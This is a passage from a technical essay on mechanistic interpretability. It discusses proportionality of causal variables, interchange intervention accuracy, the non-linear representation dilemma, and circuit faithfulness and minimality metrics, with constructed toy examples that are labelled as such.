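The coarse variable can pass under Xia and Bareinboim's definition here. If the bit influences which shades appear, making the colour red when the bit is 1 always means making it scarlet, and the network always pecks. But if the researcher draws the shade from all the red inputs regardless of the bit, a third of the draws are crimson, and the chance of a peck when the bit is 1 falls to two thirds. The first procedure predicts what happens if the usual process still determines the shade, while the second tests whether red would still be enough for a peck if something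 else determined it.

Even when sources and bases are drawn independently, the score depends on how often each input occurs. The share of mismatches is the share of crimson among the sources multiplied by the share of bit 1 among the bases, here 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If both shares were one half, IIA would be 75 per cent. A worst-case measure would ignore these frequencies, but it would still depend on whether the researcher includes any pairs with a crimson source and a base with bit 1.

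### Scarlet or cyan

The philosophical debate about proportionality contains a similar problem. James Woodward's 2010 definition requires a cause-variable to convey accurate information about when each state of the effect would occur, and to draw only distinctions that make a difference to the effect. Franklin-Hall argues that, for a yes-or-no effect, this amounts to a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and those of the effect.

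In the original pigeon example, red / not red has such a match with peck / not peck, but so does a variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and doesn't peck at cyan, so neither value is redundant. The definition therefore gives no reason to prefer red / not red, which seems to be at the right level. The problem is general, because we can describe the actual cause as finely as we like and pair it with one equally fine alternative that would have changed the outcome.

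Requiring the variable to cover all the relevant possibilities would rule out scarlet / cyan, but Franklin-Hall replies that it would also favour variables that are too broad. Suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had fed her, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her brain. A variable with the values "red target or food or tickling or stimulation" and "none of these" covers even more possibilities than red / not red, but hardly any scientist would offer it as an explanation.

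Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, argues that the two cases differ. On his view, an explanation should identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. Changing the target to cyan is one way of making it not red, so the explanation in terms of red already includes the information in scarlet / cyan. It also implies that green would have prevented the peck and that crimson would not have.

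We can't work out from the longer list what would have happened if she had changed only the colour, because setting its variable to "none of these" would mean controlling the colour, the food, the tickling and the stimulation together. The explanation that cites red and the longer list each contain information the other lacks, so preferring more information doesn't force us to choose the list.

Fang and Zhang reach a similar result by treating scarlet / cyan as a refinement of red / not red. Their definition also doesn't count the longer list as a coarser version of red / not red. If the target isn't red, someone may or may not have tickled the pigeon, so "not red" doesn't fall under either value of the list variable.

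Woodward's own reply gives up more because, according to Blanchard, it drops the ban on idle distinctions. The revised definition favours variables that represent the dependence of the effect more fully, which counts against scarlet / cyan. But without the ban, a variable with a separate value for every shade is no worse than red / not red. Woodward made the change partly because of an example from Shapiro and Sober, in which an effect Y equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. It seems odd to insist that "X was 3 or 22" explains Y better than "X was 3". Blanchard is not convinced that the example justifies the change. If Woodward is right, though, proportionality no longer includes the coarseness condition, and a fidelity score can miss needless detail in an algorithm without missing a failure of proportionality.

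These replies support red / not red because of what it implies about colours other than scarlet and cyan, and only tests on those other colours can check the implications. Suppose the researcher removes crimson from the five inputs. Scarlet and cyan, each with both bits, then give 16 combinations, and four variables score perfectly on all of them.

| First variable in the algorithm | Matches without crimson | Matches with all five inputs |
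| --- | --- | --- |
| red / not red | 16 of 16 | 23 of 25 |
| scarlet / not scarlet | 16 of 16 | 22 of 25 |
| scarlet / cyan | 16 of 16 | not defined for crimson |
| scarlet / crimson / not red, with the bit | 16 of 16 | 25 of 25 |

The first three variables sort the four remaining inputs identically, so no test on those inputs can distinguish between these variables. The fourth variable also sorts the inputs this way, because none of them produces its extra value.

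The context bit also shows that Fang and Zhang's reply depends on the facts of Sophie's case. Although the claim about red is more informative than the claim about scarlet / cyan, it is false in this network when the bit varies. If the three colours are the only ones, scarlet / cyan is determinate and has no determinate coarsening, so it meets their definition of proportionality even though it omits crimson. The variable with all three colours also meets the definition. Proportionality picks out a single variable only after the researcher has decided which states the variable must cover.

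### Mapping where an algorithm holds

A researcher who can't choose the right range of inputs in advance can look for it in her results. The method in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, introduced earlier with a logic task, first builds a graph with one point for each input and connects two inputs if swaps in both directions match the algorithm's prediction. If every pair in a group is connected, the algorithm holds without exception within that group.

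Finding the largest such group is generally too slow, so a program grows groups from the best-connected inputs and accepts a group if at least 98 per cent of its pairs are connected. The researchers then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. If the classifier succeeds, the boundary is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of sample.

For the pecking network and the red / not red algorithm, eight of the graph's ten pairs of inputs are connected. The two missing connections are between crimson and the inputs with a bit of 1. The largest fully connected group contains the four inputs other than crimson, which is the range of the scarlet / cyan variable. Crimson's exclusion indicates the missing distinction, since crimson and scarlet are both red but only crimson has failed swaps.

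The method works similarly in trained models, with less tidy results:

| Task | Model | Starting result | Regions found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluate (o₁ and o₂) or o₃ | GPT-2 small | IIA of about 0.78 | "o₁ and o₂" true; "o₁ and o₂" false |
| Answer a question about one of ten similar statements | Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 24% of pairs connected | statements near the ends; statements in the middle |
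| Recall the language of a city | Llama-3.1-8B | IIA of 14.3%; about 10% of pairs connected | English; Spanish; all other languages |

In the logic task, the failed swaps also counted against a rival formula, "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)". This formula always gives the same answer as the original, so GPT-2's behaviour alone could not have ruled it out.

In the second task, the model reads statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answers a question such as "Who filled a cup?". The hypothesis is that it finds the position of the relevant statement and looks up the answer there. Swaps worked well for the first three positions and the last, but badly for the six in between. When the researchers used position to classify new inputs, the good group had an IIA of 90 per cent, with 81 per cent of its pairs connected. Features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's activations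 into many components with only a few active at once, separated the groups more accurately than position did, raising these figures to 98 and 97 per cent.

The third task was to isolate a city's language from other facts about it, such as its country and time zone. The English and Spanish groups each had an IIA of about 98 per cent. But within a group of English-speaking cities, each swap replaces English with English, so the algorithm predicts no change, and a subspace that carried no information about language would also score well. The high scores therefore don't show that the subspace isolates language, and the researchers conclude that it is only weakly faithful. The good group in the second task is stronger evidence because it contains four positions, so many of its swaps change the variable.

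An explanation that restricts an algorithm to a region is also less simple than the algorithm itself. "The network pecks at red, except at crimson when the bit is 1" draws the same distinctions as the three-valued variable, with one of them stated as an exception. In practice, the method needs a hypothesis to start from, and the researchers have tested it mostly on single-variable hypotheses.

### Activations outside the normal range

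The two failed swaps in the pecking network also both combine crimson with a bit of 1. Each value occurs among the five inputs, but no input has both.

Swaps of subspaces can produce new combinations in less obvious ways. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a swap can change the answer as predicted by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. A three-unit network of the kind they discuss shows how. Its input x is 0 or 1, and it computes

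a = x, b = 0, c = x, output = 2b + c.

Unit a has no connection to the output, and unit b never varies, so x reaches the output only through c. Suppose a search proposes that the direction halfway between a and b carries x. The researcher tests it as follows:

1. She runs the base input 0, which gives (a, b, c) = (0, 0, 0), and the source input 1, which gives (1, 0, 1).
2. The source's component along the proposed direction is (½, ½, 0), and the base's is (0, 0, 0).
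3. Replacing one with the other changes the base's activations to (½, ½, 0).
4. The output is now 2 × ½ + 0 = 1, which is the source's answer.

The swap works for all four combinations of base and source, so IIA is 100 per cent. But it never changes c, the only unit that normally carries x to the output. It works by giving b a nonzero value, although b is 0 on every input.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that explanations people would consider good can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the subspaces. The dispute was partly about what a successful swap shows. In the three-unit network, the score correctly describes how the output responds to the swap, but it is misleading as evidence of where x travels in an ordinary run.

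Later evidence suggests that unusual activations are common. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* measures how far three methods move activations from their natural distribution: shifting them along the average difference between two groups, editing them with a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search. It uses the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. All three methods produced larger distances than a baseline comparison between natural activations and other natural activations, even though such methods often predict behaviour accurately.

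A shift of this kind need not invalidate a result. If the swap had changed only unit a in the three-unit network, the output would have stayed the same, however extreme the new value was. But when later parts of the network respond to the shift, it can distort the score in either direction. It makes a false hypothesis look perfect in the three-unit network, and it may make a coarse variable in the pecking network look worse than it is on the inputs that actually occur.

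Excluding swaps that produce unusual states affects the two networks differently. In the pecking network, 23 of the 25 swaps produce a combination of colour and bit that also occurs in an input, so this filter keeps ten more swaps than the same-bit rule did. The red / not red algorithm is right on all 23. In the three-unit network, only swaps whose base and source are the same input leave the activations in their normal range, so the apparent evidence disappears.

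Whether to exclude such states depends on what the researcher wants to explain. If crimson never occurs with a bit of 1, the two failures are irrelevant to the network's ordinary behaviour. If that input can occur but is missing from her sample, they are early evidence that her algorithm will fail.

### What a fidelity report should state

A single percentage leaves all of these choices out, so a report on a coarse variable should give several details about the interventions behind it:

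- the range of states the variable covers, and how often each realisation of each value came up. Without crimson, a perfect score for "red" is also a perfect score for "scarlet".
- how the researcher paired bases with sources, including any rule that kept a feature such as the bit the same, and which inputs she excluded
- how many swaps changed the variable's value, and how many exchanged different realisations of one value. Swaps that change the value test whether it matters, and swaps between realisations test determinacy.
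- where the failures occurred, and whether she chose the regions before or after seeing them. If she chose them afterwards, she should give a score on new inputs.
- how far the swapped activations were from natural ones, compared with the ordinary variation among natural activations, and the score for those that stayed within that variation

In the pecking network, the variable red / not red predicts the answer for all five inputs and for 23 of the 25 colour swaps. Both failures combine crimson with a bit of 1, a combination that appears in no tested input. Only four of the 25 swaps replace one shade of red with the other, and one of those four fails, so the results give little support to the claim that all reds are interchangeable.

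## Can a flexible mapping make any algorithm fit?

A more flexible alignment would remove both of those failures. Suppose the researcher recodes the pecking network's activations before each swap and converts them back afterwards with a dictionary of her own making. For the activations that the five inputs produce, the dictionary changes nothing. For crimson with a bit of 1, it returns activations a hair's breadth from those of scarlet with a bit of 1, which also make the network peck. Red / not red now matches on all 25 swaps. (This example and the other small calculations in this section are constructed illustrations.)

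The network is the same as before, and the algorithm's colour variable still has only two values. But the map now contains the rule "treat crimson as scarlet when the bit is 1", which relies on the distinction that the algorithm leaves out.

Distributed alignment search limits this kind of trick because it recodes a layer only by rotating it. The definition of exact abstraction does not restrict recoding to rotations.

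### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible recoding of a layer is allowed, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, given a few conditions. The abstraction covers all interchange interventions, including swaps of several parts at once and swaps whose source run itself contained a swap. The theorem has five assumptions:

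- The possible inputs are countable, so that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of sentences and of digital images.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs always produce different activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds with probability 1 for a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) with random initial weights, ignoring rounding.
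- Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network rank it above all others.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one spare unit in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are mild for a large language model, but they exclude some networks, such as the small matching network, whose first inner layer doesn't distinguish the pairs 0,0 and 1,1.

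The proof builds the map one layer at a time:

1. Assign each of the algorithm's variables to one coordinate of the recoded layer, and leave at least one coordinate unassigned.
2. Choose a recoding in which every single coordinate identifies the layer's entire state. This is possible because there are only countably many states to label and uncountably many real numbers to label them with. Since no layer loses information, the state identifies the input, so the value of any variable can be worked out from its coordinate.
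3. A swap now combines coordinates from different runs into a mixture that no ordinary run produces. The swapped coordinate identifies the source and the spare coordinate identifies the base, so the mixture determines what the algorithm would answer.
4. The map back to activations is still undefined for these mixtures. Send each one to a state from which the rest of the network gives the algorithm's answer. At least one such state exists, because every answer is reachable. Networks are continuous, so a whole region around that state gives the same answer. The region has more than enough states for each mixture to get its own, which keeps the recoding reversible.

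In the last step, the map back works like a table that lists the algorithm's answer for every possible swap, so the network only has to pass on the answer it receives. My dictionary for crimson was such a table with one useful entry.

Sutter and colleagues call the construction a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of swaps or that it would work on new ones.

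### Results with three classes of map

They therefore tested how much flexibility a learned map needs. The identity map leaves a layer's units as they are, and a search picks the best units for each variable. The linear maps are rotations and reflections. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network, which becomes more flexible with more layers or units.

The main task was again hierarchical equality, but each object was now a list of four random numbers. The network had three inner layers of 16 units. The experiments also used Pythia, a family of small language models with saved training checkpoints. Its task was to complete sentences in which two people are introduced and one gives something to the other, so the right continuation is the recipient's name. The algorithm for this task has one binary variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first.

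A third task used three comparisons, p, q and r, and asked for "(p and q) or (q and r)". One algorithm computes "p and q" and "q and r" separately. The other computes "p or r" and q, and gives the same answers. The researchers trained one network to follow the first algorithm, so they knew which was right for that network.

| Network | Algorithm | IIA with linear map | IIA with non-linear map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
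| Equality, trained | both comparisons | much lower in the third layer than before it | near-perfect in every layer |
| Equality, trained | copy the first object | about 50% | about 50% |
| Equality, untrained | both comparisons | lower, and rises with training | over 80% |
| Pythia 410M, trained | order of names | close to perfect | perfect |
| Pythia 410M, untrained | order of names | well short of perfect | perfect |
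| Logic, trained to use "p and q" | "p and q", "q and r" | perfect from the second layer | near-perfect |
| Logic, trained to use "p and q" | q, "p or r" | about 75% from the second layer | near-perfect |

The identity map generally did worst on the equality task. The researchers had built one algorithm into the logic network. The linear map fitted it better than its rival, but the non-linear map fitted both almost equally well. When they trained another network on the rival algorithm, the linear map again fitted the algorithm used in training better, and the non-linear map again fitted both.

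The theorem doesn't cover the untrained networks, since they don't solve the task. They can still score highly because IIA measures the output after a swap, and the map can be chosen so that the mixed activations produce the right answer. If the base and source were the same input, recoding the activations and converting them back would change nothing, and the network would give its ordinary answer, which is often wrong. But randomly drawn pairs are hardly ever identical. Comparing IIA with the network's accuracy without swaps, as Sutter and colleagues do, reveals the problem.

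The Pythia results also show that simpler maps became sufficient as the model learned the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn it at around step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map had a near-perfect score at every checkpoint, including those before the model could do the task, so its score alone would not have shown this change. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and the linear map's score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

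### Were the maps hard to learn?

In their paper with Harding, Geiger and colleagues stress how difficult these maps were to find, writing that the maps "could not even be learned using multi-layered reversible neural networks". If this were generally true, the theorem would pose little practical danger. But the original results support it for only one of the main algorithms, the one that copies the first object. Reversible networks learned near-perfect maps for most of the others.

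During learning, the score on the Pythia task often stayed low for a long time and then jumped. The two smallest Pythia models needed higher numerical precision. For one of five versions of the 410M model, the researchers found no good map after training, even though the model had learned the task. They attribute this failure mainly to how they trained the map.

Sutter and colleagues also tested the algorithm that copies the first object. When trained on 1,000 swaps, the non-linear map scored over 99 per cent on them, but when trained on 1,280,000 it scored no more than 55 per cent even on its training data. The network had kept some information about the objects, since no two of 1,280,000 inputs produced the same activations. But inputs with the same results for both comparisons could have extremely similar activations. In the third layer, the closest such pair was about 45 times closer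 than the closest pair with different results. Separating such inputs requires a very intricate map, and they conclude that theirs probably lacked the capacity. The failure is therefore a limit of this map, and a larger one might succeed.

### An older objection in a stronger form

Philosophers faced a similar problem decades earlier. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that naive theories of computation make it trivially easy for a physical system to implement a program. If implementation requires only a mapping from the system's states to the program's, even a cooling stone qualifies, because we can pair each of the program's states, in order, with the stone's next temperature. David Chalmers replied that an implementation must also match the program's parts to parts of the system and reproduce the causal relations between them. Causal abstraction makes this requirement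 precise, and the stone fails it. But the theorem by Sutter and colleagues shows that a network can meet the requirement for any algorithm that solves its task, as long as we don't restrict how we divide the network into parts. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument.

### Allowing only linear maps

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. One reason is that the later parts of a network begin by taking weighted sums of activations, so they can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract. Another is that, in the logic task, only the restricted maps distinguished the true algorithm from its rival.

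The restriction fails if a network stores a variable non-linearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found an example in 2024 when they trained small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, to repeat a sequence. The networks stored each symbol as a vector whose direction encoded the symbol and whose order of magnitude encoded its position. If the same symbol appeared twice, both occurrences lay along the same line, so no choice of directions could separate them.

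Evidence from large language models is less clear. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues count as evidence of non-linear encoding. But a circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate that plane, so a linear map may still capture the variable. Geiger and colleagues treat such cases as multidimensional linear features and know of no pretrained large language model that realises a causal variable non-linearly.

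Sutter and colleagues suggest that even the linear map may have partly learned the task in the Pythia experiments, because IIA with this map was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy. They find the linear map intuitively more trustworthy because its score follows the model's performance, but say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. They recommend linear maps when researchers have independent reason to think that the network stores the relevant features linearly.

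### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

One could instead allow any map but require it to work on new inputs, since a table of answers is useless for swaps that aren't in it. In the Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, the non-linear map no longer worked on the untrained 410M model. On the trained model it still scored perfectly, and the linear map did reasonably well.

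This is good evidence that the map for the untrained model depended on the particular names. But testing on new inputs doesn't always separate a true algorithm from a false one. In the logic task, the objects were random lists of numbers, so the objects in the test swaps were almost certainly not in the map's training data. The non-linear map still fitted both algorithms, so it had evidently learned a general rule for converting one procedure into the other.

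A more demanding test changes the kind of input. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can say whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If she follows the matching algorithm, she should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, provided that she can tell them apart. They cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues that ran a similar test on language models. For instance, the price task from earlier can use Canadian dollars or Turkish lira, which should not affect a comparison of numbers. Locating causal variables with linear maps helped predict whether a model would answer such variants correctly, including some on which other prediction methods could fail.

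Geiger and colleagues expect a map to generalise in this way only if it picks out something the network itself uses. There is no reason to expect an arbitrary recoding to put the arrows in the right place.

### A variable matched to the wrong node

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows that even a simple mapping can be misleading. It describes a model with two inputs that are always equal (0,0 or 1,1). Only one of them affects the output. A simple algorithm represents the input with a single variable, and the mapping matches this variable to the irrelevant input. The algorithm still counts as valid under the post's definition of abstraction, because every intervention on it has a counterpart in the model with the same result.

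Whether interchange interventions would catch a wrong alignment depends on which maps the researcher allows. Suppose a network copies its inputs x₁ and x₂ to the units h₁ and h₂ and then outputs h₁. A researcher wrongly aligns the algorithm's variable with h₂. When she replaces the value of h₂ on the base input (0,0) with its value on the source input (1,1), the network still outputs 0, while the algorithm predicts 1. The network's output matches the algorithm's prediction for only two of the four combinations of base and source.

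Now she recodes the units as

u = h₁ − h₂, v = h₂,

and aligns the variable with v. The new coordinate v is always the same number as h₂, so she is still reading the variable off the irrelevant unit. But when she replaces v with 1 and leaves u at 0, converting back gives h₁ = u + v = 1, and the network outputs 1. All four combinations now match. This recoding is linear and reversible, though it isn't a rotation. It succeeds because holding u fixed forces h₁ to change along with h₂.

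The mistake would show up on the input 0,1, where the network outputs 0 and the algorithm predicts 1. One commenter suggests that the explanation should state the condition x₁ = x₂. The post's author agrees that the explanation's predictions would then be correct, but denies that it would be a good account of the mechanism, because the algorithm names the wrong cause even on inputs where it predicts the right output. This also matters for proportionality, which compares more and less specific descriptions of one cause and so assumes that the researcher has found the right cause.

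### Accepting that implementation is cheap

Geiger and colleagues distinguish implementing an algorithm from explaining well, so they can keep their definition of implementation permissive. Their example is a circuit for the matching task that seems to use the wrong method. One inner variable, D₁, records whether the first pair matches, but it has no effect on the output. The output copies the other inner variable, D₂, which computes the final answer directly from all four inputs.

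The matching algorithm needs a variable B₁ for the first pair and a variable B₂ for the second. We can recode D₁ and D₂ to get both. B₁ is D₁, and B₂ is "same" when D₁ and D₂ agree and "different" when they don't. To swap B₁, we take its value from the source, keep B₂ from the base and convert back to D₁ and D₂. The conversion sets D₂ to "yes" exactly when the new B₁ matches B₂, and the output copies D₂, so every swap agrees with the algorithm. Swapping D₁ without recoding would never change the output, so it would agree with the algorithm only when the first pairs of base and source have the same status, which is half the time.

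The algorithm's last step, comparing B₁ with B₂, takes place entirely in the conversion. Many people would deny that the circuit follows the algorithm, but Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that it does, in a minimal sense. Using the conversion, a researcher can control the circuit exactly as the algorithm predicts and change one of the algorithm's variables without disturbing the others. If explaining a system just means being able to control it and to answer questions about what would have happened, the explanation is complete. Geiger and colleagues attribute the feeling that something is wrong to our expectation that a good explanation should also help us predict what the system will do with new inputs or after further training.

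This position is consistent, but it makes a perfect fidelity score much less informative. If every algorithm that solves the task can count as implemented, the score can't help us choose between them, and whatever makes one of them proportional must come from the additional standards for explanation.

### Comparing grain through different maps

The pecking network shows what goes wrong when someone compares the grain of two algorithms and ignores their maps.

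| Algorithm | Map | Values of the colour variable | Matching swaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red / not red | activations as they are | 2 | 23 of 25 |
| red / not red | with the dictionary | 2 | 25 of 25 |
| scarlet / crimson / not red, with the bit | activations as they are | 3 | 25 of 25 |

The algorithm in the middle row is the best by values and matches alone, since it is perfectly faithful and coarser than the one in the last row. But the explanation as a whole is no coarser, because its dictionary depends on the bit and on whether the colour is crimson or scarlet, just as the algorithm in the last row does.

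The dictionary also undermines the case for determinacy, the half of proportionality that a perfect score seemed to support. All the realisations of "red" now have the same effect, but only because an intervention meant to put crimson into a base with a bit of 1 no longer does so. The score establishes determinacy for a variable that the recoding created, while the effect of redness itself still depends on the shade.

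When one variable is a coarser version of another, a researcher can avoid the problem by using the same recoding for both. Merging two values never requires a new recoding, because she only has to give two sets of activations the same label. The earlier comparison of the two-valued and three-valued versions of B₁ was fair in this respect, since both used the units h₁ and h₂ without recoding. If a coarser variable matches the network only after she gives it a separate, more flexible recoding, she hasn't shown that the finer distinctions are unnecessary.

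For algorithms that differ in their steps, a researcher can at least restrict both to the same class of maps, but the result may then depend on how the network stores its variables as well as on which algorithm it follows. In ordinary networks trained on the logic task, the linear score for "p and q" and "q and r" rose in the last two layers early in training and then fell, while the non-linear score stayed near-perfect. Sutter and colleagues hypothesise that the networks kept the algorithm but switched to a non-linear encoding. If so, a researcher who allowed only linear maps would wrongly conclude that the networks had abandoned the algorithm.

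The alternative is to allow different maps and account for their complexity. She could report each algorithm's score under increasingly flexible maps, or penalise each map for its description length. Researchers who train probes, small classifiers that read information out of networks, have long debated how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity. They have proposed both of these methods and others, but Sutter and colleagues note that they never settled the question.

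## Do circuit minimality tests penalise superfluous detail?

Researchers who look for circuits in neural networks already count one kind of complexity against an explanation, namely the number of parts it uses. A circuit is a set of a network's components that together produce some behaviour. A researcher who proposes one usually checks that the behaviour survives without the rest of the network, and that no component in the circuit is idle. The second check, minimality, resembles the coarseness condition, which also rules out detail that makes no difference. (Calculations in this section without a named source are constructed illustrations.)

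### Running a circuit on its own

Researchers represent a network as a graph and define a circuit as a part of that graph that runs from input to output. The nodes are components, such as single units or a transformer's attention heads (which move information from one word's position to another). The edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another.

A researcher can't run the circuit on its own, because its components need input from the rest of the network. Instead, she runs the whole network and knocks out every component outside the circuit by replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the task. Zero can be a poor choice, because later components may rely on receiving a typical value. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) reports noisy results with zeros and uses averages instead.

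Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small names the person who receives something, a task that Sutter and colleagues later gave to Pythia. If Mary and John are at a shop and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. They measured success by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher in 99.3 per cent of sentences. To knock out a component, they replaced its output with its average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This average preserves the sentence's grammar but not the fact that one name occurs twice.

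The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect the repeated name, others turn attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the circuit C works normally, and F(M) the average for the whole model. C \ K is the circuit with a set of components K knocked out as well. Wang and colleagues set three criteria:

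- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K of components in the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in the circuit, there is some set K of other components in the circuit for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

The last criterion includes the set K because removing v alone can have little effect when other components compensate. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads had taken over the copying. They called the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers.

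Removing a single component can have almost no effect on a network's performance if the network has backups, even if that component normally performs the task. Suppose a network contains two identical sub-circuits and succeeds if either one does. Removing part of the first leaves the network's success rate at 100 per cent. If a researcher knocks out the second sub-circuit beforehand, the same removal reduces the rate from 100 per cent to 0.

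| Criterion | Result for the 26-head circuit |
| --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | The circuit falls short of the model by 0.46, so it keeps 87% of the logit difference |
| Completeness | Small differences for random sets K and for whole classes of heads, but up to 3.09 for sets chosen to expose a gap |
| Minimality | Every component has some K for which it changes the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's total |

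The minimality criterion is lenient because a head only has to matter after the prior knockout of one set K, and with 26 heads there are about 34 million possible sets for each head.

Requiring completeness also favours larger circuits. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a naive one of 13 heads, which leaves out the backups and some others. The naive circuit's ordinary performance differs from the model's by only 0.1, a closer match than the full circuit achieves with twice as many heads. The argument for keeping the other heads is that the naive circuit behaves much less like the model once some of its heads are removed. Whether a backup head is superfluous therefore depends on which interventions the explanation has to cover.

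### Comparing edges with useless ones

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, test edges instead of heads. For an edge e in a circuit C, they measure

δ(e, C) = E | score of C − score of C without e |,

averaged over the inputs of a task. To decide how large this number must be for the edge to count as necessary, they need to know what it looks like for edges that do nothing. They add a random path to the circuit, assume that it is irrelevant, and measure the effect of removing one of its new edges. Repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times gives a reference distribution.

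The null hypothesis for an edge e* in the original circuit C* is

P( δ(e*, C*) > δ(added edge, enlarged circuit) ) > 0.9.

In words, removing e* has a bigger effect than removing a useless edge, for more than 90 per cent of the useless edges. If this hypothesis is rejected for any edge in the circuit, that edge is unnecessary and the circuit fails the test.

| Circuit's task | Network | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
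| Reverse a sequence | built by hand to contain the circuit | passes |
| Compute the share of x's in a sequence | built by hand to contain the circuit | passes |
| Continue a repeated pattern | small transformer | passes |
| Predict the next variable name in code documentation | small transformer | passes |
| Identify the indirect object | GPT-2 small | fails; about 20% of edges are removable |
| Give a war or similar event an end year after its start year | GPT-2 small | fails; about 50% of edges are removable |

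The two circuits that fail are still significantly more faithful than random circuits 90 per cent the size of the original model.

The indirect object circuit passed the 2022 minimality criterion but fails this one. Part of the reason may be that Shi and colleagues remove each edge while the rest of the circuit is intact, so an edge that matters only after another part has failed will appear to have no effect. The failure is therefore weak evidence against the backup heads. It does suggest that a good deal of the circuit contributes little in ordinary runs, since removing a fifth of the edges together hardly affects faithfulness.

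Passing the test is also weaker evidence of minimality than it sounds, because the null hypothesis is that each edge is needed and a circuit passes whenever the data fail to show otherwise. Shi and colleagues divide the permitted error rate by the number of edges they test, so the evidence against any one edge must be stronger in a larger circuit. They found that even the code documentation circuit could lose a few edges without becoming less faithful. The useless edges used for comparison had effects of almost exactly zero, so an edge with a tiny effect could still exceed them.

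### Setting a price for an edge

Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their program, ACDC, starts with the whole graph, works back from the output, and removes an edge e if

D(M, C without e) − D(M, C) < τ.

D measures how far the circuit's predictions differ from the model's, usually as KL divergence. An edge stays only if keeping it reduces the divergence by at least the threshold τ. The researcher has to choose τ, which sets a trade-off between detail and error, and no neutral way to set such a trade-off was found in an earlier section. Small errors can also accumulate, so a thousand removals at a threshold of 0.01 could together raise the divergence by almost 10.

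The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in *MIB* (2025), avoids choosing a single threshold by scoring a method's circuits at many sizes. Let m be performance on the task, ∅ the model with everything knocked out, and C_k the circuit the method proposes when it may keep a share k of the network. Faithfulness is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

so it is 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for the full model. The benchmark then reports two areas:

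- **circuit performance ratio (CPR)** = ∫ f(C_k) dk, where higher is better
- **circuit-model distance (CMD)** = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, where lower is better.

The integrals run from 0 to 1, and researchers estimate them from about ten circuit sizes between 0.1 and 100 per cent. The two scores differ in how they count components that hurt performance. GPT-2 small has two "negative name mover" heads that lower the score of the correct name. Leaving them out can make a circuit perform better than the model, which raises the circuit's CPR but worsens its CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CMD for explaining the full algorithm and CPR for finding the components that make the model perform well. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) rejects giving credit for harmful components and puts its CMD results in an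 appendix.

Both scores penalise superfluous detail, which IIA allows. A copy of the whole network has perfect IIA, but a method that needs the whole network to reproduce the behaviour does badly at every smaller size.

The penalty is slight among small circuits, though. Suppose a method's faithfulness rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows to a share s of the network, then stays at 1. Its CPR is 1 − s/2, which is 0.9995 when s is 0.1 per cent and 0.995 when s is 1 per cent. Ten times as many edges lower the score by less than 0.005, but a person trying to understand the circuit would surely notice the extra edges.

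A component can also look idle because of how the researcher tests it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly minor changes to the knockout procedure have large effects on faithfulness scores. The scores also depend on the inputs. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), one method's circuit for two-person sentences had a poor faithfulness score of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses the related problem that a different set of examples can lead a search to a different circuit.

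### Circuits with a proof of minimality

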